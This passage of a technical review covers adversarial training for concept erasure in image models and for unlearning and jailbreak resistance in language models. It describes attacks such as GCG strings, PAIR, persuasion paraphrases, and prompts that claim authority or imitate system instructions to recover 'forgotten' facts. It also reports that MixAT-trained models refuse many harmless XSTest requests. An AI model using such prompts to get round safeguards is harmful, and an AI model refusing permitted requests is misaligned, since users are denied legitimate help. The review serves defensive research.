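The comparison lacks a SAGE model trained without any search, which would show how much the search itself adds. The only baseline without a search is ESD, which edits the denoiser and has no protective terms, whereas every SAGE version in the table edits the text encoder and has these terms. As with AdvUnlearn, some of the improvement may come from the choice of which component to edit.

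### S-GRACE: holding the search near the concept

S-GRACE, from October 2025, also edits the text encoder, but it uses CLIP's similarity in the opposite way. Yin and colleagues had found that RACE's search, which relies on a single noise sample, produces embeddings that represent the concept poorly. They keep the single sample, to save computing time, and add a term that holds the search close to the concept:

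$$L_{\text{search}} = \lVert n - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_{\text{adv}}, t)\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\big(1 - \text{sim}(f_{\theta^*}(c),\, f_{\theta^*}(c_{\text{adv}}))\big)$$

The squared difference is the same as in RACE, with $c_{\text{adv}}$ denoting the adversarial embedding. Here both $c$ and $c_{\text{adv}}$ are token embeddings. The new term is small when the original text encoder produces nearly the same summary for $c_{\text{adv}}$ as for the concept.

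This similarity is essentially SAGE's $H_2$. SAGE lowers it to reach new wordings, while S-GRACE raises it to prevent drift. Both choices can make sense because the searches otherwise differ. In SAGE, $H_1$ keeps the search on the concept. S-GRACE scores each embedding on only one noisy latent, which an embedding can fit by chance without representing the concept, and the added term rules out many of these chance fits.

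The attack success rate depends strongly on $\lambda$, the strength of the pull towards the concept. For nudity, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded in 73.94% of cases with $\lambda = 0$, 12.68% with $\lambda = 0.1$ and 37.32% with $\lambda = 0.5$, so a moderate pull works much better than none, but too strong a pull loses much of the gain.

It is less clear that the term works by producing better adversarial embeddings. When Yin and colleagues added it to RACE's scheme in their comparison of search quality, the CLIP score for nudity rose from 22.64 to 23.42. The average over three concepts rose from 23.79 to 24.73, still slightly below AdvUnlearn's scheme. These gains are small compared with the drop in ASR from 73.94% to 12.68%, although the quality test used a weaker setting of $\lambda$ (0.01 for nudity). The measurement also somewhat favours the term, because a search guided by one CLIP model's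 similarities is likely to produce pictures that another CLIP model scores highly.

### A replacement without a name

Editing a model to remove a concept also requires choosing what the model should produce instead. UCE and LoRAShield use a hand-picked word, such as "clothed". A good replacement is close to the concept in meaning without being associated with it, but finding one can take a lot of computing time. S-GRACE gets its replacement directly from the adversarial embedding.

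For each adversarial embedding, let $u$ be the original encoder's vector for the target concept, $v$ its vector for the adversarial embedding, and $x$ the edited encoder's vector for that same embedding. The erasure part of the loss is

$$\big[1 + \text{sim}(u, x)\big] + \alpha\,\big[1 - \text{sim}(v, x)\big]$$

with $\alpha = 1.2$. The left bracket pushes the new output away from the target concept. The right bracket keeps the output similar to what the adversarial embedding originally meant. (A further term protects prompts that should stay the same.)

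If all three vectors have length 1, the loss is lowest when $x$ points in the direction of $\alpha v - u$. Suppose the adversarial embedding has a similarity of 0.8 to the target. The ideal output then has a similarity of −0.06 to the target, which makes the two nearly perpendicular, and 0.55 to the embedding's original meaning. In this case the edit removes the concept and keeps part of the rest.

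However, when the adversarial embedding's similarity to the target is 0.95, the ideal output's is still 0.35. At a similarity of exactly 1, the ideal output is the target concept, so making no edit minimises the loss. A real edit will not reach these ideal outputs, because all prompts share the same weights and training is short. But the calculation suggests that a large $\lambda$ hurts because the search returns embeddings so close to the concept that the loss does little to move them. Yin and colleagues instead attribute the harm to lower-quality adversarial embeddings.

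Without the right bracket, the ideal output is $-u$, the exact opposite of the concept's vector, which may not correspond to any sensible prompt. Consistent with this, setting $\alpha = 0$ reduced the ASR to zero but also made the model useless, with an FID of 91.12 compared with 15.01 for the full method.

The method also depends on a language model, though not for synonyms. GPT-4 lists words that often appear alongside the target concept but are unrelated to it, and the edit protects these words. When Yin and colleagues used Llama 3 to produce the list, the ASR for nudity rose from 12.68% to 23.94%. They also acknowledge that the boundary of the replacement is unclear. Nobody chooses the replacement, so someone has to look at the images to find out what it is.

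### S-GRACE on nine concepts

Yin and colleagues tested with ordinary prompts and with the attacks P4D, Ring-A-Bell and UnlearnDiffAtk. The table gives the average ASR over these tests for ESD, S-GRACE and the best earlier method they compared. STEREO, which appears in the table, is another erasure method that uses adversarial search.

| Target concept | ESD | Best earlier method | S-GRACE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
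| Nudity | 48.77% | 16.38% (AdvUnlearn) | 8.80% |
| Violence | 69.53% | 58.30% (RACE) | 22.52% |
| Illegal activity | 67.67% | 61.67% (RACE) | 50.68% |
| Van Gogh's style | 19.50% | 0.00% (Receler, STEREO) | 0.00% |
| Picasso's style | 14.00% | 8.50% (RACE) | 1.00% |
| Church | 43.00% | 3.00% (Receler) | 2.00% |
| Parachute | 30.50% | 12.50% (AdvUnlearn) | 1.00% |
| Garbage truck | 13.50% | 0.50% (Receler) | 0.00% |
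| Tench (a fish) | 18.50% | 2.50% (Receler) | 0.50% |

S-GRACE has the lowest or joint-lowest average attack success rate (ASR) for every concept. For most objects the lead is tiny, and each test had only 50 prompts. For nudity, S-GRACE did not have the lowest ASR in every test. Under Ring-A-Bell, its ASR was 5.63%, compared with 1.10% for Receler and zero for CPE, which also uses adversarial search.

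Violence shows the largest gain in percentage points, but that comparison omits AdvUnlearn. The comparison for illegal activity omits both AdvUnlearn and Ring-A-Bell. Illegal activity remains close to unprotected, with an ASR of 73.47% under UnlearnDiffAtk. CLIP guidance evidently doesn't solve the problem RACE had with the vague phrase "illegal activity".

S-GRACE can also erase a combination of concepts, such as Mickey Mouse standing in front of Cinderella's castle. The UnlearnDiffAtk attack produced this scene in 94% of cases before the edit and in none afterwards. RACE also reduced the attack's success rate to zero but did more damage to ordinary pictures.

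### AEGIS: changing what the edit moves away from

RACE and S-GRACE search for harmful inputs to the edited model. Li and colleagues do too, but also ask which point the edit should move away from, and argue that the word "nudity" may be a poor choice.

They compared "nudity" with "naked", "sexual", "erotic" and "impure" by giving each word to the original denoiser at the noisiest step and measuring the distances between its predictions. The predictions for "nudity" and "naked" were close together, and those for the other three words were much further away. After ESD had erased "nudity", the predictions for "nudity" and "naked" had moved a long way from the original model's, but those for the other three words had changed little. The edited model still produced nudity for 20.42% of ordinary test prompts.

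Li and colleagues' explanation is that related words form a cluster, and "nudity" lies towards its edge. Moving the model away from an edge point can leave most of the cluster intact. They suspect that attack prompts tend to lie near the centre, so moving the model away from the centre should protect against more of them.

They also prove a lower bound on how far an edit moves a prediction. If the training target is a distance $D$ from the original prediction for a word, and training ends within a distance $e$ of that target, the prediction must have moved at least $D - e$. In the running ESD example, the original prediction was 0.5 and the target −0.1, so $D$ is 0.6. If training ends 0.1 short, the prediction has moved by at least 0.5. A more distant target therefore guarantees a larger change, but only for the word used in training, not for "sexual" or "erotic", the words that caused the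 problem.

### How AEGIS updates its target

AEGIS replaces the concept in ESD's formula with an adjustable prompt $c'$, one token of which it can change. The update is a sign-gradient step, like those in projected gradient descent, that lowers

$$\lVert \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c',t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)\rVert^2 + \lVert \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c',t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c,t)\rVert^2$$

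The original model's prediction for $c'$ should be close to both the edited model's current prediction for the concept and the original model's prediction for the concept. The sum is smallest when the prediction for $c'$ is halfway between these two. As the edit changes the model, the halfway point moves, and $c'$ changes with it.

Suppose the original model predicts 0.2 without a prompt and 0.5 for the concept, and the edited model now predicts 0.1 for the concept. The halfway point between the two models' predictions for the concept is 0.3. With $\eta = 1$, ESD's formula then gives a training target of 0.2 − (0.3 − 0.2) = 0.1, which the edited model has already reached. Plain ESD's target would be −0.1. In this idealised case, the moving target makes the edit milder for the word itself, so any gain in robustness would have to come from changing the direction of the edit. The real search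 only approximates this, because a single token may not reproduce the halfway prediction.

The formula uses two predictions for one word and includes no related words such as "naked" or "sexual", so the claim that $c'$ lands near the centre of a cluster is a hypothesis about what the search finds. Li and colleagues describe $c'$ as an approximation of the centre, but write in an appendix that it should be far from the centre. The formula supports the first description, since both of its terms pull $c'$ towards the concept. The contradiction may come from using "target" for both the point the edit moves away from and the point it moves towards.

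The full method searches twice before each weight update. One search adjusts $c'$ for the frozen model, and the other finds an adversarial prompt for the edited model, as AdvUnlearn does. Each search takes one step, starting from where it ended in the previous round.

### AEGIS under attack

Li and colleagues edit the denoiser and erase nudity, Van Gogh's style and churches. The table compares AEGIS with four of the baselines:

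| Concept and attack | ESD | AdvUnlearn | Receler | STEREO | AEGIS |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nudity, P4D | 87.94% | 80.14% | 65.49% | 45.77% | 12.06% |
| Nudity, UnlearnDiffAtk | 73.24% | 64.79% | 64.79% | 14.08% | 8.45% |
| Nudity, Ring-A-Bell | 69.72% | 59.86% | 20.42% | 7.04% | 3.52% |
| Van Gogh, P4D | 62% | 58% | 62% | 48% | 36% |
| Van Gogh, UnlearnDiffAtk | 36% | 38% | 36% | 30% | 12% |
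| Van Gogh, Ring-A-Bell | 42% | 30% | 38% | 24% | 10% |
| Church, P4D | 70% | 62% | 56% | 42% | 28% |
| Church, UnlearnDiffAtk | 60% | 58% | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| Church, Ring-A-Bell | 58% | 30% | 36% | 18% | 8% |

AEGIS leads in every row, but it did not beat every baseline. For churches, Scissorhands matched it under UnlearnDiffAtk (6%) and beat it under Ring-A-Bell (0%), though AEGIS did slightly better under P4D. For nudity, SalUn came close. Both methods badly damaged ordinary pictures. The AdvUnlearn column also makes AEGIS look better than it should, because it shows the version of AdvUnlearn that edits the denoiser rather than the more robust version that edits the text encoder.

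The protection was weaker on Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has a different text encoder and different training data. Under UnlearnDiffAtk, the attack success rate was 26.76% for nudity, 28% for Van Gogh's style and 16% for churches. These rates were still well below those for the other methods tested on that model.

The best evidence that the moving target helps comes from adding it to existing methods. With plain ESD, it lowered the ASR for nudity under UnlearnDiffAtk from 76.05% to 26.06%, with no adversarial search on the input side. With AdvUnlearn, it lowered the ASR from 64.79% to 5.63%. Removing it from the full method raised the ASR from 8.45% to 52.11%. Li and colleagues report this last difference as 65.96 percentage points, but their figures differ by 43.66. The way the method protects ordinary pictures also matters. The ASR was 26.24% without the rule that keeps the protective term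 from conflicting with erasure.

These experiments support the choice of target more strongly than the explanation for it. Li and colleagues did not compare $c'$ with, say, the average embedding of the five related words, which would have directly tested whether the centre is what matters.

### Three meanings of "semantic"

SAGE treats two prompts as semantically close if CLIP's text encoder gives them similar summaries, and it searches for prompts for which the original and edited encoders produce different summaries. S-GRACE uses the same kind of similarity to keep its search near the concept and to shape the replacement. AEGIS treats two prompts as close if the denoiser predicts similar noise for them, so its measure depends on what the image model does with a prompt.

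The success rates do not show which definition works best, because the tests differ too much. Under UnlearnDiffAtk, AdvUnlearn's ASR for nudity is 5.63% in the SAGE experiments, 21.13% in the S-GRACE experiments and 64.79% in the AEGIS experiments, which used a different version of AdvUnlearn. Much of the gap between the first two figures probably comes from the detector settings. Zhu and colleagues count four sensitive body regions with a detection threshold of 0.6, while Yin and colleagues count any body part the detector finds, with a threshold of 0.45. SAGE's 9.86% and S-GRACE's 12.68% therefore can't be ranked against each other.

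### Is closeness in CLIP closeness in meaning?

CLIP learned from images and their captions, so two phrases tend to end up close together if they go with similar pictures. This closeness is related to meaning but not identical to it. CLIP puts "dog" closer to "cat" than to "guide dog", perhaps because cats and dogs appear in similar homes and photographs. A search that follows CLIP's similarities ranks these phrases the same way. Yin and colleagues list CLIP's biases among their method's limitations.

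For concept erasure, whether a prompt makes the image model draw the target matters more than the prompt's dictionary meaning, and Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's text encoder to interpret prompts. Some evidence also supports using the encoder's summary vector in particular, since TRCE erased concepts far better by editing the response to the end-of-text token than by editing the response to the keyword. But the denoiser receives a vector for every token, and SAGE's search compares only the summary vectors, so it can miss differences between prompts in the other vectors.

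CLIP's similarity may also be a poor guide for embeddings optimised to score well, even if it is a fair guide for ordinary phrases. Such an embedding need not match any text, and CLIP's training doesn't ensure that its high similarity is meaningful. S-GRACE guards against this by also checking the denoiser's prediction, but SAGE doesn't.

AEGIS avoids CLIP's similarity score, but its own distances are also hard to interpret. At the noisiest step, the prompt has not yet shaped the picture, so the predictions may reflect broad layout more than content. The choice of words also matters. "Impure" can describe water or metal, so its large distance from "nudity" may be correct.

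A direct test would generate images from a few hundred phrases with the unedited model and check whether CLIP similarity separates the phrases that produce the target from those that don't. None of the three papers reports such a test. The closest is SAGE's result on I2P. SAGE's training prompts for nudity always contain the concept's name, yet the edited model rarely produced nudity for prompts people had written in their own words. Some protection therefore carries over to other wordings, but because the baseline is missing, it is unclear how much of that protection comes from the search.

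## The same combination in language models

An edited image model draws something else when a prompt asks for the target concept. A language model can instead refuse to answer or lack the knowledge to do so. A model that refuses still has the information in its weights, so a prompt that gets around the refusal gets the answer. Machine unlearning aims to remove the information by editing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain facts.

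The training signal also differs. ESD compares the denoiser's prediction with a target, number by number. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, so training makes a harmful answer less probable and an acceptable one more probable.

### Tokens, embeddings and activations

GCG is an attack that adds a string of real tokens to the end of a harmful request and keeps changing them to make a harmful answer more likely. This search is slow, so R2D2, a defence that trains on GCG strings, takes over 100 GPU-hours for a model with 7 billion parameters.

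Shifting embeddings, as RACE does, is much faster. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) does this for language models, while latent adversarial training (LAT) shifts the activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. However, *MixAT* (2025) reports that the protection transfers poorly to attacks made of real words. PAIR, an attack that uses a second language model to repeatedly rewrite the request, succeeded for 67.5% of harmful requests against an ordinary Llama 3 8B and for 70.0% after CAT.

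### MixAT: a search around each paraphrase

MixAT combines the embedding search with paraphrases. A language model rewrites each harmful request using 40 persuasion strategies, known together as PAP. For a request $x$ with paraphrases $R(x)$, the search covers

$$\{\,x' + \delta \;:\; x' \in R(x),\; \lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le \epsilon\,\}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the search radius and $x' + \delta$ stands for the paraphrase's embeddings plus a shift. Each paraphrase becomes a new centre, like the synonym at (0.5, 0.8) in the two-dimensional example, and the program runs a real search around it.

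By default, half of the training batches start from a paraphrase and half from the plain request. The program finds the shift that makes a known harmful answer $\hat y$ most likely, which gives the adversarial prompt $\hat x$. It then updates the model to lower

$$L = \mathbb{E}\big[\log P_\theta(\hat y\,|\,\hat x)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log P_\theta(y_s\,|\,\hat x)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log P_\theta(y\,|\,x_u)\big]$$

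The first term makes the harmful answer less likely, and the second makes a safe answer $y_s$ more likely. The third preserves the model's ability to give ordinary answers $y$ to ordinary prompts $x_u$.

Suppose the model gives the harmful answer to an adversarial prompt a probability of 0.5 and the safe answer 0.1. The first two terms add up to −0.69 + 2.30 = 1.61. If training swaps the two probabilities, the sum falls to −1.61. The first term has no lower limit, so without the third term, training could keep lowering the probability of harmful answers even if the model got worse at everything else.

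### Does the combination beat its parts?

The tests cover four open models: Zephyr-7B, Llama 3 8B, and Qwen2.5 with 14 and 32 billion parameters. The harmful requests are the first 40 in the test set of HarmBench, a standard collection, excluding those about copyright. Each model receives the plain requests and six kinds of attack: PAP paraphrases, GCG strings, three methods that refine a prompt step by step (PAIR, TAP and AutoDAN), and jailbreaks written by people.

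The main measure is the "at least one" attack success rate (ALO-ASR), which counts a request as a failure if any of these attempts works. If one attack succeeds on four of the 40 requests and another succeeds on four others, each has an ASR of 10%, but the ALO-ASR is 20%. Like a worst-case loss, the ALO-ASR is closer to the real risk than an average.

| Training | Zephyr-7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen2.5 32B |
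|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 100% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Embedding search only (CAT) | 67.5% | 82.5% | 92.5% | 82.5% |
| Paraphrases only | 77.5% | 70% | 85% | 100% |
| Both, in separate batches | 22.5% | 37.5% | – | – |
| Search around paraphrases (MixAT) | 15% | 25% | 15% | 7.5% |
| MixAT with some GCG strings | 7.5% | 15% | 5% | – |

This is much better evidence for combining the two techniques than LoRAShield's ablation. Each technique alone leaves most requests open to at least one attack, and combining them protects most of those requests. The two techniques also fail against different attacks. On Zephyr, training on paraphrases alone cut the ASR of PAP to 2.5% but left GCG at 55%, while CAT cut GCG to 12.5% but left PAIR at 55%.

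PAP had an ASR of zero against MixAT, which is unsurprising because PAP was part of the training. PAIR, TAP and AutoDAN were not used in training, and none exceeded an ASR of 7.5% on any of the four models. MixAT remained weakest against GCG, which had an ASR between 5% and 22.5%.

The abstract's claim of an ALO-ASR below 20% is not true of Llama 3 8B. The better methods also differ by only a few requests, since each of the 40 requests accounts for 2.5 percentage points. Repeating the attacks on the same Zephyr model gave 12.5%, 17.5% and 15%. The main tests used models compressed to four bits per weight, and a Zephyr model trained and tested without compression had an ALO-ASR of 22.5%.

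Other ablations help explain the gain:

- **Share of paraphrases.** With no paraphrases, Zephyr's ALO-ASR was 75%. Using them in a tenth of the batches lowered it to 22.5%. Larger shares gave values between 5% and 20%, with no clear trend.
- **Searching around the paraphrases.** When the program trained on paraphrases and shifted embeddings in separate batches, the ALO-ASR ranged from 15% to 72.5% depending on the mix.
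- **Repeating the search.** When the program generated all the adversarial prompts in advance on the original model, the ALO-ASR doubled, from 12.5% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 52.5% on Llama 3. As with image models, the search has to follow the weights as they change.

### Refusing too much

MixAT makes models refuse many harmless requests. The original models answered at least 98% of the 250 harmless requests in XSTest, which tests for such refusals. After MixAT, Zephyr answered 74%, Llama 3 answered 40%, and the two Qwen models answered 40.4% and 47.2%.

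Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell by only 0.4 to 2.1 points. MT-Bench, which rates open-ended replies, fell by 7.1 points for Zephyr and by 15 to 23 for the others. *MixAT* calls its trade-off between robustness and utility the best of the methods compared. That seems generous, because the models refuse more than half of the harmless requests in XSTest, although CAT does about as badly on that test and is far less robust.

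The default settings may be partly to blame. When every batch started from a paraphrase, Zephyr answered 93.6% of the XSTest requests and its ALO-ASR was 12.5%, but the ASR for plain harmful requests rose from zero to 7.5%. Searching around short, plain requests may teach the model to refuse short, harmless questions. But three runs with the default settings gave XSTest scores of 62.8%, 74% and 88.4%, so a single run is weak evidence.

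Training Zephyr with MixAT took four hours on two A100 GPUs and cost about $11, compared with $20 for CAT and an estimated $192 for R2D2. MixAT costs less than CAT mainly because it trains for 300 steps instead of 760. Adding the GCG strings raised the training time on one H200 GPU from about two hours to 16.

MixAT stores its changes in a LoRA adapter, so it is easy to see that the harmful knowledge is still in the model. Lowering the adapter's strength raises the attack success rate, and setting it to zero restores the original model. Someone who has the adapter as a separate file can run the model without it.

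### Latent Adversarial Robustification: making a factual edit hold

A factual edit can also fail when the input changes slightly. For example, after a model's answer to a question about a photograph is corrected, the old answer may return if the question is reworded or the photograph is altered. *Beyond Binary Edits* (2026) addresses this for multimodal language models, which take images as well as text. Its Latent Adversarial Robustification (LAR) uses adversarial search to create variants of the edited question. The method is for knowledge edits, not harmful requests, so it is not evidence that a model can resist jailbreaks.

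The aim is a formal version of the goal of semantic augmentation. A "knowledge unit" is a set of image and text pairs that share the correct answer $y^*$. An edit is robust if the model gives $y^*$ for every pair in the set and its answers outside the set stay the same.

LAR doesn't list the pairs. It joins the embeddings of the image and the question into one vector $z$ and looks for a shift that makes the new answer as unlikely as possible:

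$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon} L_{\text{ce}}\big(f_\theta(z+\delta),\, y^*\big)$$

Here $L_{\text{ce}}$ is the cross-entropy loss, which is high when the model gives $y^*$ a low probability. The program takes one gradient step from each of several random starting points to produce several variants.

The edit then has to treat all the variants alike. The program records the model's internal vector for the original question and for each variant, scales every vector to length 1 and stacks them in a matrix. If all the vectors are identical, the matrix has only one nonzero singular value. With singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, the alignment loss is

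$$L_{\text{align}} = -\log\frac{\exp(\sigma_1/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\sigma_j/\tau)}$$

where $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss responds. With one variant and $\tau = 1$, two identical vectors have singular values 1.41 and 0 and a loss of 0.22. Two perpendicular vectors have singular values 1 and 1 and a loss of 0.69. The full loss adds two ordinary terms, one for getting the edited answer right and one for leaving unrelated answers alone.

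The paper's claim that all vectors in a rank-one matrix are identical is not quite right, because two exactly opposite vectors also give singular values of 1.41 and 0. Small shifts are unlikely to reverse a vector, so this probably matters little in practice.

The search radius is a bigger concern because LAR searches a ball around a single input, while *Beyond Binary Edits* itself points out that rephrased inputs often lie far apart in the model's internal space. The paper proposes setting the radius by increasing the shift until a separate model judges that the original model's answer has changed in meaning. This test checks only the answer, so a shifted embedding that no longer corresponds to any sensible question could still pass. LAR may therefore make an edit smoother around the original wording without reaching distant paraphrases, which is the same limitation as in image models. MixAT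 avoids this limitation by starting from real paraphrases.

### Asking a forgetful model differently

Facts removed by unlearning may resurface when someone asks for them in another way. Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026) presents a controlled study of whether this happens, and *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the study in detail.

Gupta and colleagues used TOFU, a dataset of 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers about each. Because the authors don't exist, the model can only know about them from this dataset. The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B on all 200 and then applied several unlearning methods. For the attack tests, the models had to forget two authors, or 40 questions.

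These tests covered four methods that change the model's weights. NPO and SimNPO lower the probability of the original answers, AltPO also rewards plausible substitutes, and RMU redirects the model's internal representations of the material. On ordinary questions, several scored above 0.91 for "forget quality", which measures how closely the model behaves like one never trained on the two authors.

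A second language model then wrote eight kinds of prompt for each question and revised the ones that failed. Some prompts reworded the question, for example as a hypothetical or as multiple choice. Others used role-play, claimed authority or imitated system instructions. This produced 1,280 responses across the four methods. A judge model scored how much of the correct answer each response revealed, and a score above 0.2 counted as a success.

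After unlearning, the attack success rate (ASR) was between 72.8% and 84.3%, compared with 87.5% before it. *AI 遺忘機制破功 微軟研究揭對抗提示洩漏率逾七成* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese press report on the study, adds that prompts claiming authority or imitating system instructions averaged 86.6%. Unlearning therefore made almost no difference against the strongest prompts. Multiple-choice prompts were the least effective, at 45% to 70%, according to the same report.

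These figures probably overstate how much of the knowledge came back. The threshold of 0.2 is lenient, and when people checked ten responses, they agreed with the automatic decision on only seven. Some prompts also include part of the information in the text that the model has to continue. Even a model that had never seen the two authors in training might therefore have an ASR above zero, so its score would be a better reference point than 0%. Still, the small gap between the edited and unedited models is hard to explain if the edit removed the facts.

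In seven other languages, plain versions of the questions recovered the information in only 33 of 1,116 tests, or 2.95%. These tests used no attack, and a small model that learned the facts in English may never have been able to give them in Hindi or Arabic, so the low rate does not show that the facts are safe in other languages.

Supposedly forgotten information may resurface even when the question isn't reworded. Most tests have the model pick the most probable token every time, whereas chat services usually sample among likely tokens. *Leak@k* found that the information reliably resurfaces under such sampling. Refusals have a milder version of this problem. With the MixAT version of Llama 3, making the sampling more random barely changed the average ASR, but it raised the chance of at least one harmful reply in ten attempts.

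Users can also reach a forgotten fact indirectly. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) shows that a model can often infer an apparently erased fact from related facts it retains.

### Faces in a vision-language model

Paraphrases did much less damage in a test with pictures. Lin, Jia and colleagues (2026) compared 13 unlearning methods in *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*. They made Qwen2.5-VL-3B forget three celebrities while keeping seven others, with 500 photographs of each.

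The table shows how often the model still recognised the three people under four kinds of question. Questions in the "hint" column include some context, such as the person's profession, without identifying them. The last column shows how often the model named the seven other people when asked in the usual way.

| Method | Usual question | Paraphrase | Yes or no | With a hint | Others recognised |
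|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 77.33% | 83.00% | 98.00% | 89.67% | 81.14% |
| SimNPO | 0.33% | 0.33% | 84.67% | 0.67% | 0.86% |
| RMU | 46.00% | 2.00% | 76.67% | 79.33% | 40.57% |
| SLUG | 4.33% | 25.33% | 88.67% | 32.67% | 21.29% |
| RAZOR | 6.00% | 7.00% | 93.00% | 15.00% | 40.29% |
| MMUnlearner | 0.00% | 0.00% | 41.00% | 0.00% | 86.86% |
| HFRU | 0.33% | 0.33% | 4.00% | 0.33% | 99.14% |

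Only SLUG became clearly worse when the question was paraphrased. Asking whether the picture showed a particular person had a much larger effect. A model edited with SimNPO almost never produced the name but still said yes 84.67% of the time when the question included it. It also stopped naming nearly everyone else, so its apparent forgetting was mostly a failure to name people at all. A model that tends to say yes would also score highly on this test, so it may overstate how much recognition remains.

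HFRU had the best results overall. MMUnlearner did slightly better on three of the four kinds of question, but HFRU did far better on yes-or-no questions and still named the other people 99.14% of the time. HFRU edits only the vision encoder, which turns the picture into embeddings. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that it removes the visual concept rather than just suppressing the name. The explanation fits the results, but RAZOR also edits the vision encoder and did badly on yes-or-no questions, so editing that component is not enough on its own.

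Lin and colleagues also retrained the edited models on photographs of the forgotten people. With SLUG, retraining on 1% of the photographs, roughly a dozen, reversed more than 80% of the forgetting. With MMUnlearner, the forgetting lasted until the retraining used half of them. Retraining on unrelated pictures did not restore the names.

*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) objects that tests of this kind often teach the model new information, which makes it hard to tell old knowledge from new. The objection applies here because the retraining supplies the names, but a dozen photographs are probably too few to teach a model three faces from scratch.

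### Paraphrases before the edit

All the methods so far use paraphrases or searches during the edit. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, asked whether it matters how the model first learned the fact.

Wu and colleagues trained three models, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B, on facts about invented people. They trained one version of each model on a single sentence per fact and another on three paraphrases per fact. One dataset had 862 facts, 100 of which the models later had to forget. They then removed facts with two simple methods. Gradient ascent trains the model to do worse on the texts to forget. The task vector method trains a copy of the model to memorise those texts, then subtracts the resulting change from the original weights.

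Before any unlearning, training on paraphrases made Llama 2 better at completing facts in new wording. After training on one sentence per fact, it gave the right completion an average probability of 0.95 for the training sentence but only 0.47 for a new paraphrase. After training on three paraphrases per fact, the averages were 0.92 and 0.68.

Wu and colleagues found that models trained on paraphrases forgot facts more effectively, even though they had learned them better. This held for both the training sentences and wordings the models had never seen. A possible explanation is that training on several wordings leads the model to store one shared version of the fact, so an edit made through one wording also affects the others. Facts were harder to remove when the training text mixed them with facts the model had to keep.

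This advice helps people who train or fine-tune a model, but not those who want to edit a finished one. The experiments also cover only facts added by fine-tuning, and the much larger body of knowledge from a model's original training may behave differently.

### Is the knowledge still in the weights?

A model may still hold a fact that prompts and searches fail to recover. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) retrained edited models on some of the forgotten facts and tested them on others that nobody could guess from the first group, so the retraining didn't supply the answers. The models recovered at least 88% of their original accuracy, so most of the information had only been hidden. A summary by MATS, the research programme Deeb took part in, adds that tests on facts learned in fine-tuning may make unlearning look more robust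 than it is. TOFU is a test of this kind.

Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap, in Anthropic's fellowship programme, examined 23 public models that had undergone unlearning of knowledge about cyberattacks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026). The models' accuracy on a 1,987-question multiple-choice test had fallen towards chance. But when Shone and Dunlap compared the probabilities that each model assigned to the text of the possible answers, 14 of the 23 still ranked the right one first for most questions that the original model had answered correctly.

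The methods with the best scores on the standard test worked like a backdoor. After unlearning, certain neurons responded 20 to 100 times more strongly to text about cybersecurity, which disrupted the model's calculation of the answer. In some models, restoring a small group of altered neurons brought the answers back. With NPO, SimNPO and two other methods, the model seemed to work out the answer in its middle layers and suppress it near the end. The study did not test whether any of these models could help someone carry out an attack.

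A low multiple-choice score is therefore weak evidence of removal. *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) warns that such tests may also miss what a model writes in free text. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) concludes that no standard evaluation reliably distinguishes suppression from real forgetting.

Truly erasing dangerous knowledge from a model may be difficult because facts are connected. Shone and Dunlap suggest that a method that did so might do badly on current tests, since it would also damage related harmless knowledge. Existing methods already do some of this damage. Ko, Just and Fleming (2025), in *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, found cases where, after unlearning, a model gave irrelevant or nonsensical replies to as many as 98.7% of the test questions that the original model could answer.

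The alternative is to keep dangerous knowledge separate from the start. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) add a group of extra neurons to every layer for each category of sensitive knowledge. During training, text from a category updates only that category's group, which the developer can later switch off. A reworded prompt should then recover little of that knowledge. Anthropic describes the results as preliminary and has not used the method in its production models.

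## Tests on prompts the edit never saw

Most results for image models so far come from the team that built the method, and another team's tests of the same method can give quite different results. In *SafeRedir*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the attack UnlearnDiffAtk against ESD and AdvUnlearn, as Zhang and colleagues had done when they introduced AdvUnlearn. The table compares the attack success rates (ASR).

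| Method | Target concept | ASR, Zhang and colleagues | ASR, Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| ESD | Nudity | 73.24% | 56.25% |
| ESD | Van Gogh's style | 36% | 69.38% |
| ESD | Church | 60% | 23.44% |
| AdvUnlearn | Nudity | 21.13% | 4.69% |
| AdvUnlearn | Van Gogh's style | 2% | 53.12% |
| AdvUnlearn | Church | 6% | 7.81% |

AdvUnlearn has a lower ASR than ESD for every concept in both papers, but the rates themselves differ between the papers. AdvUnlearn's ASR for Van Gogh's style is the lowest of any concept in one paper and by far the highest in the other. Both papers use the same attack, so the difference probably comes from the test prompts and from how each team decided whether a picture was in Van Gogh's style.

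### What a sound test needs

The test prompts must be held out from both the search and the augmentation. Removing exact duplicates is not enough. If one language model writes both the training variants and the test prompts, the two sets share that model's patterns, which was a weakness of the T2VUnlearning experiment. Prompts from another source, such as people's own requests, make a fairer test.

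The attack also has to adapt to the defence, because fixed attack prompts can make an edit look much safer than it is, as P4D's results against AdvUnlearn suggested. If the defence includes a filter, the attack should target the filter too.

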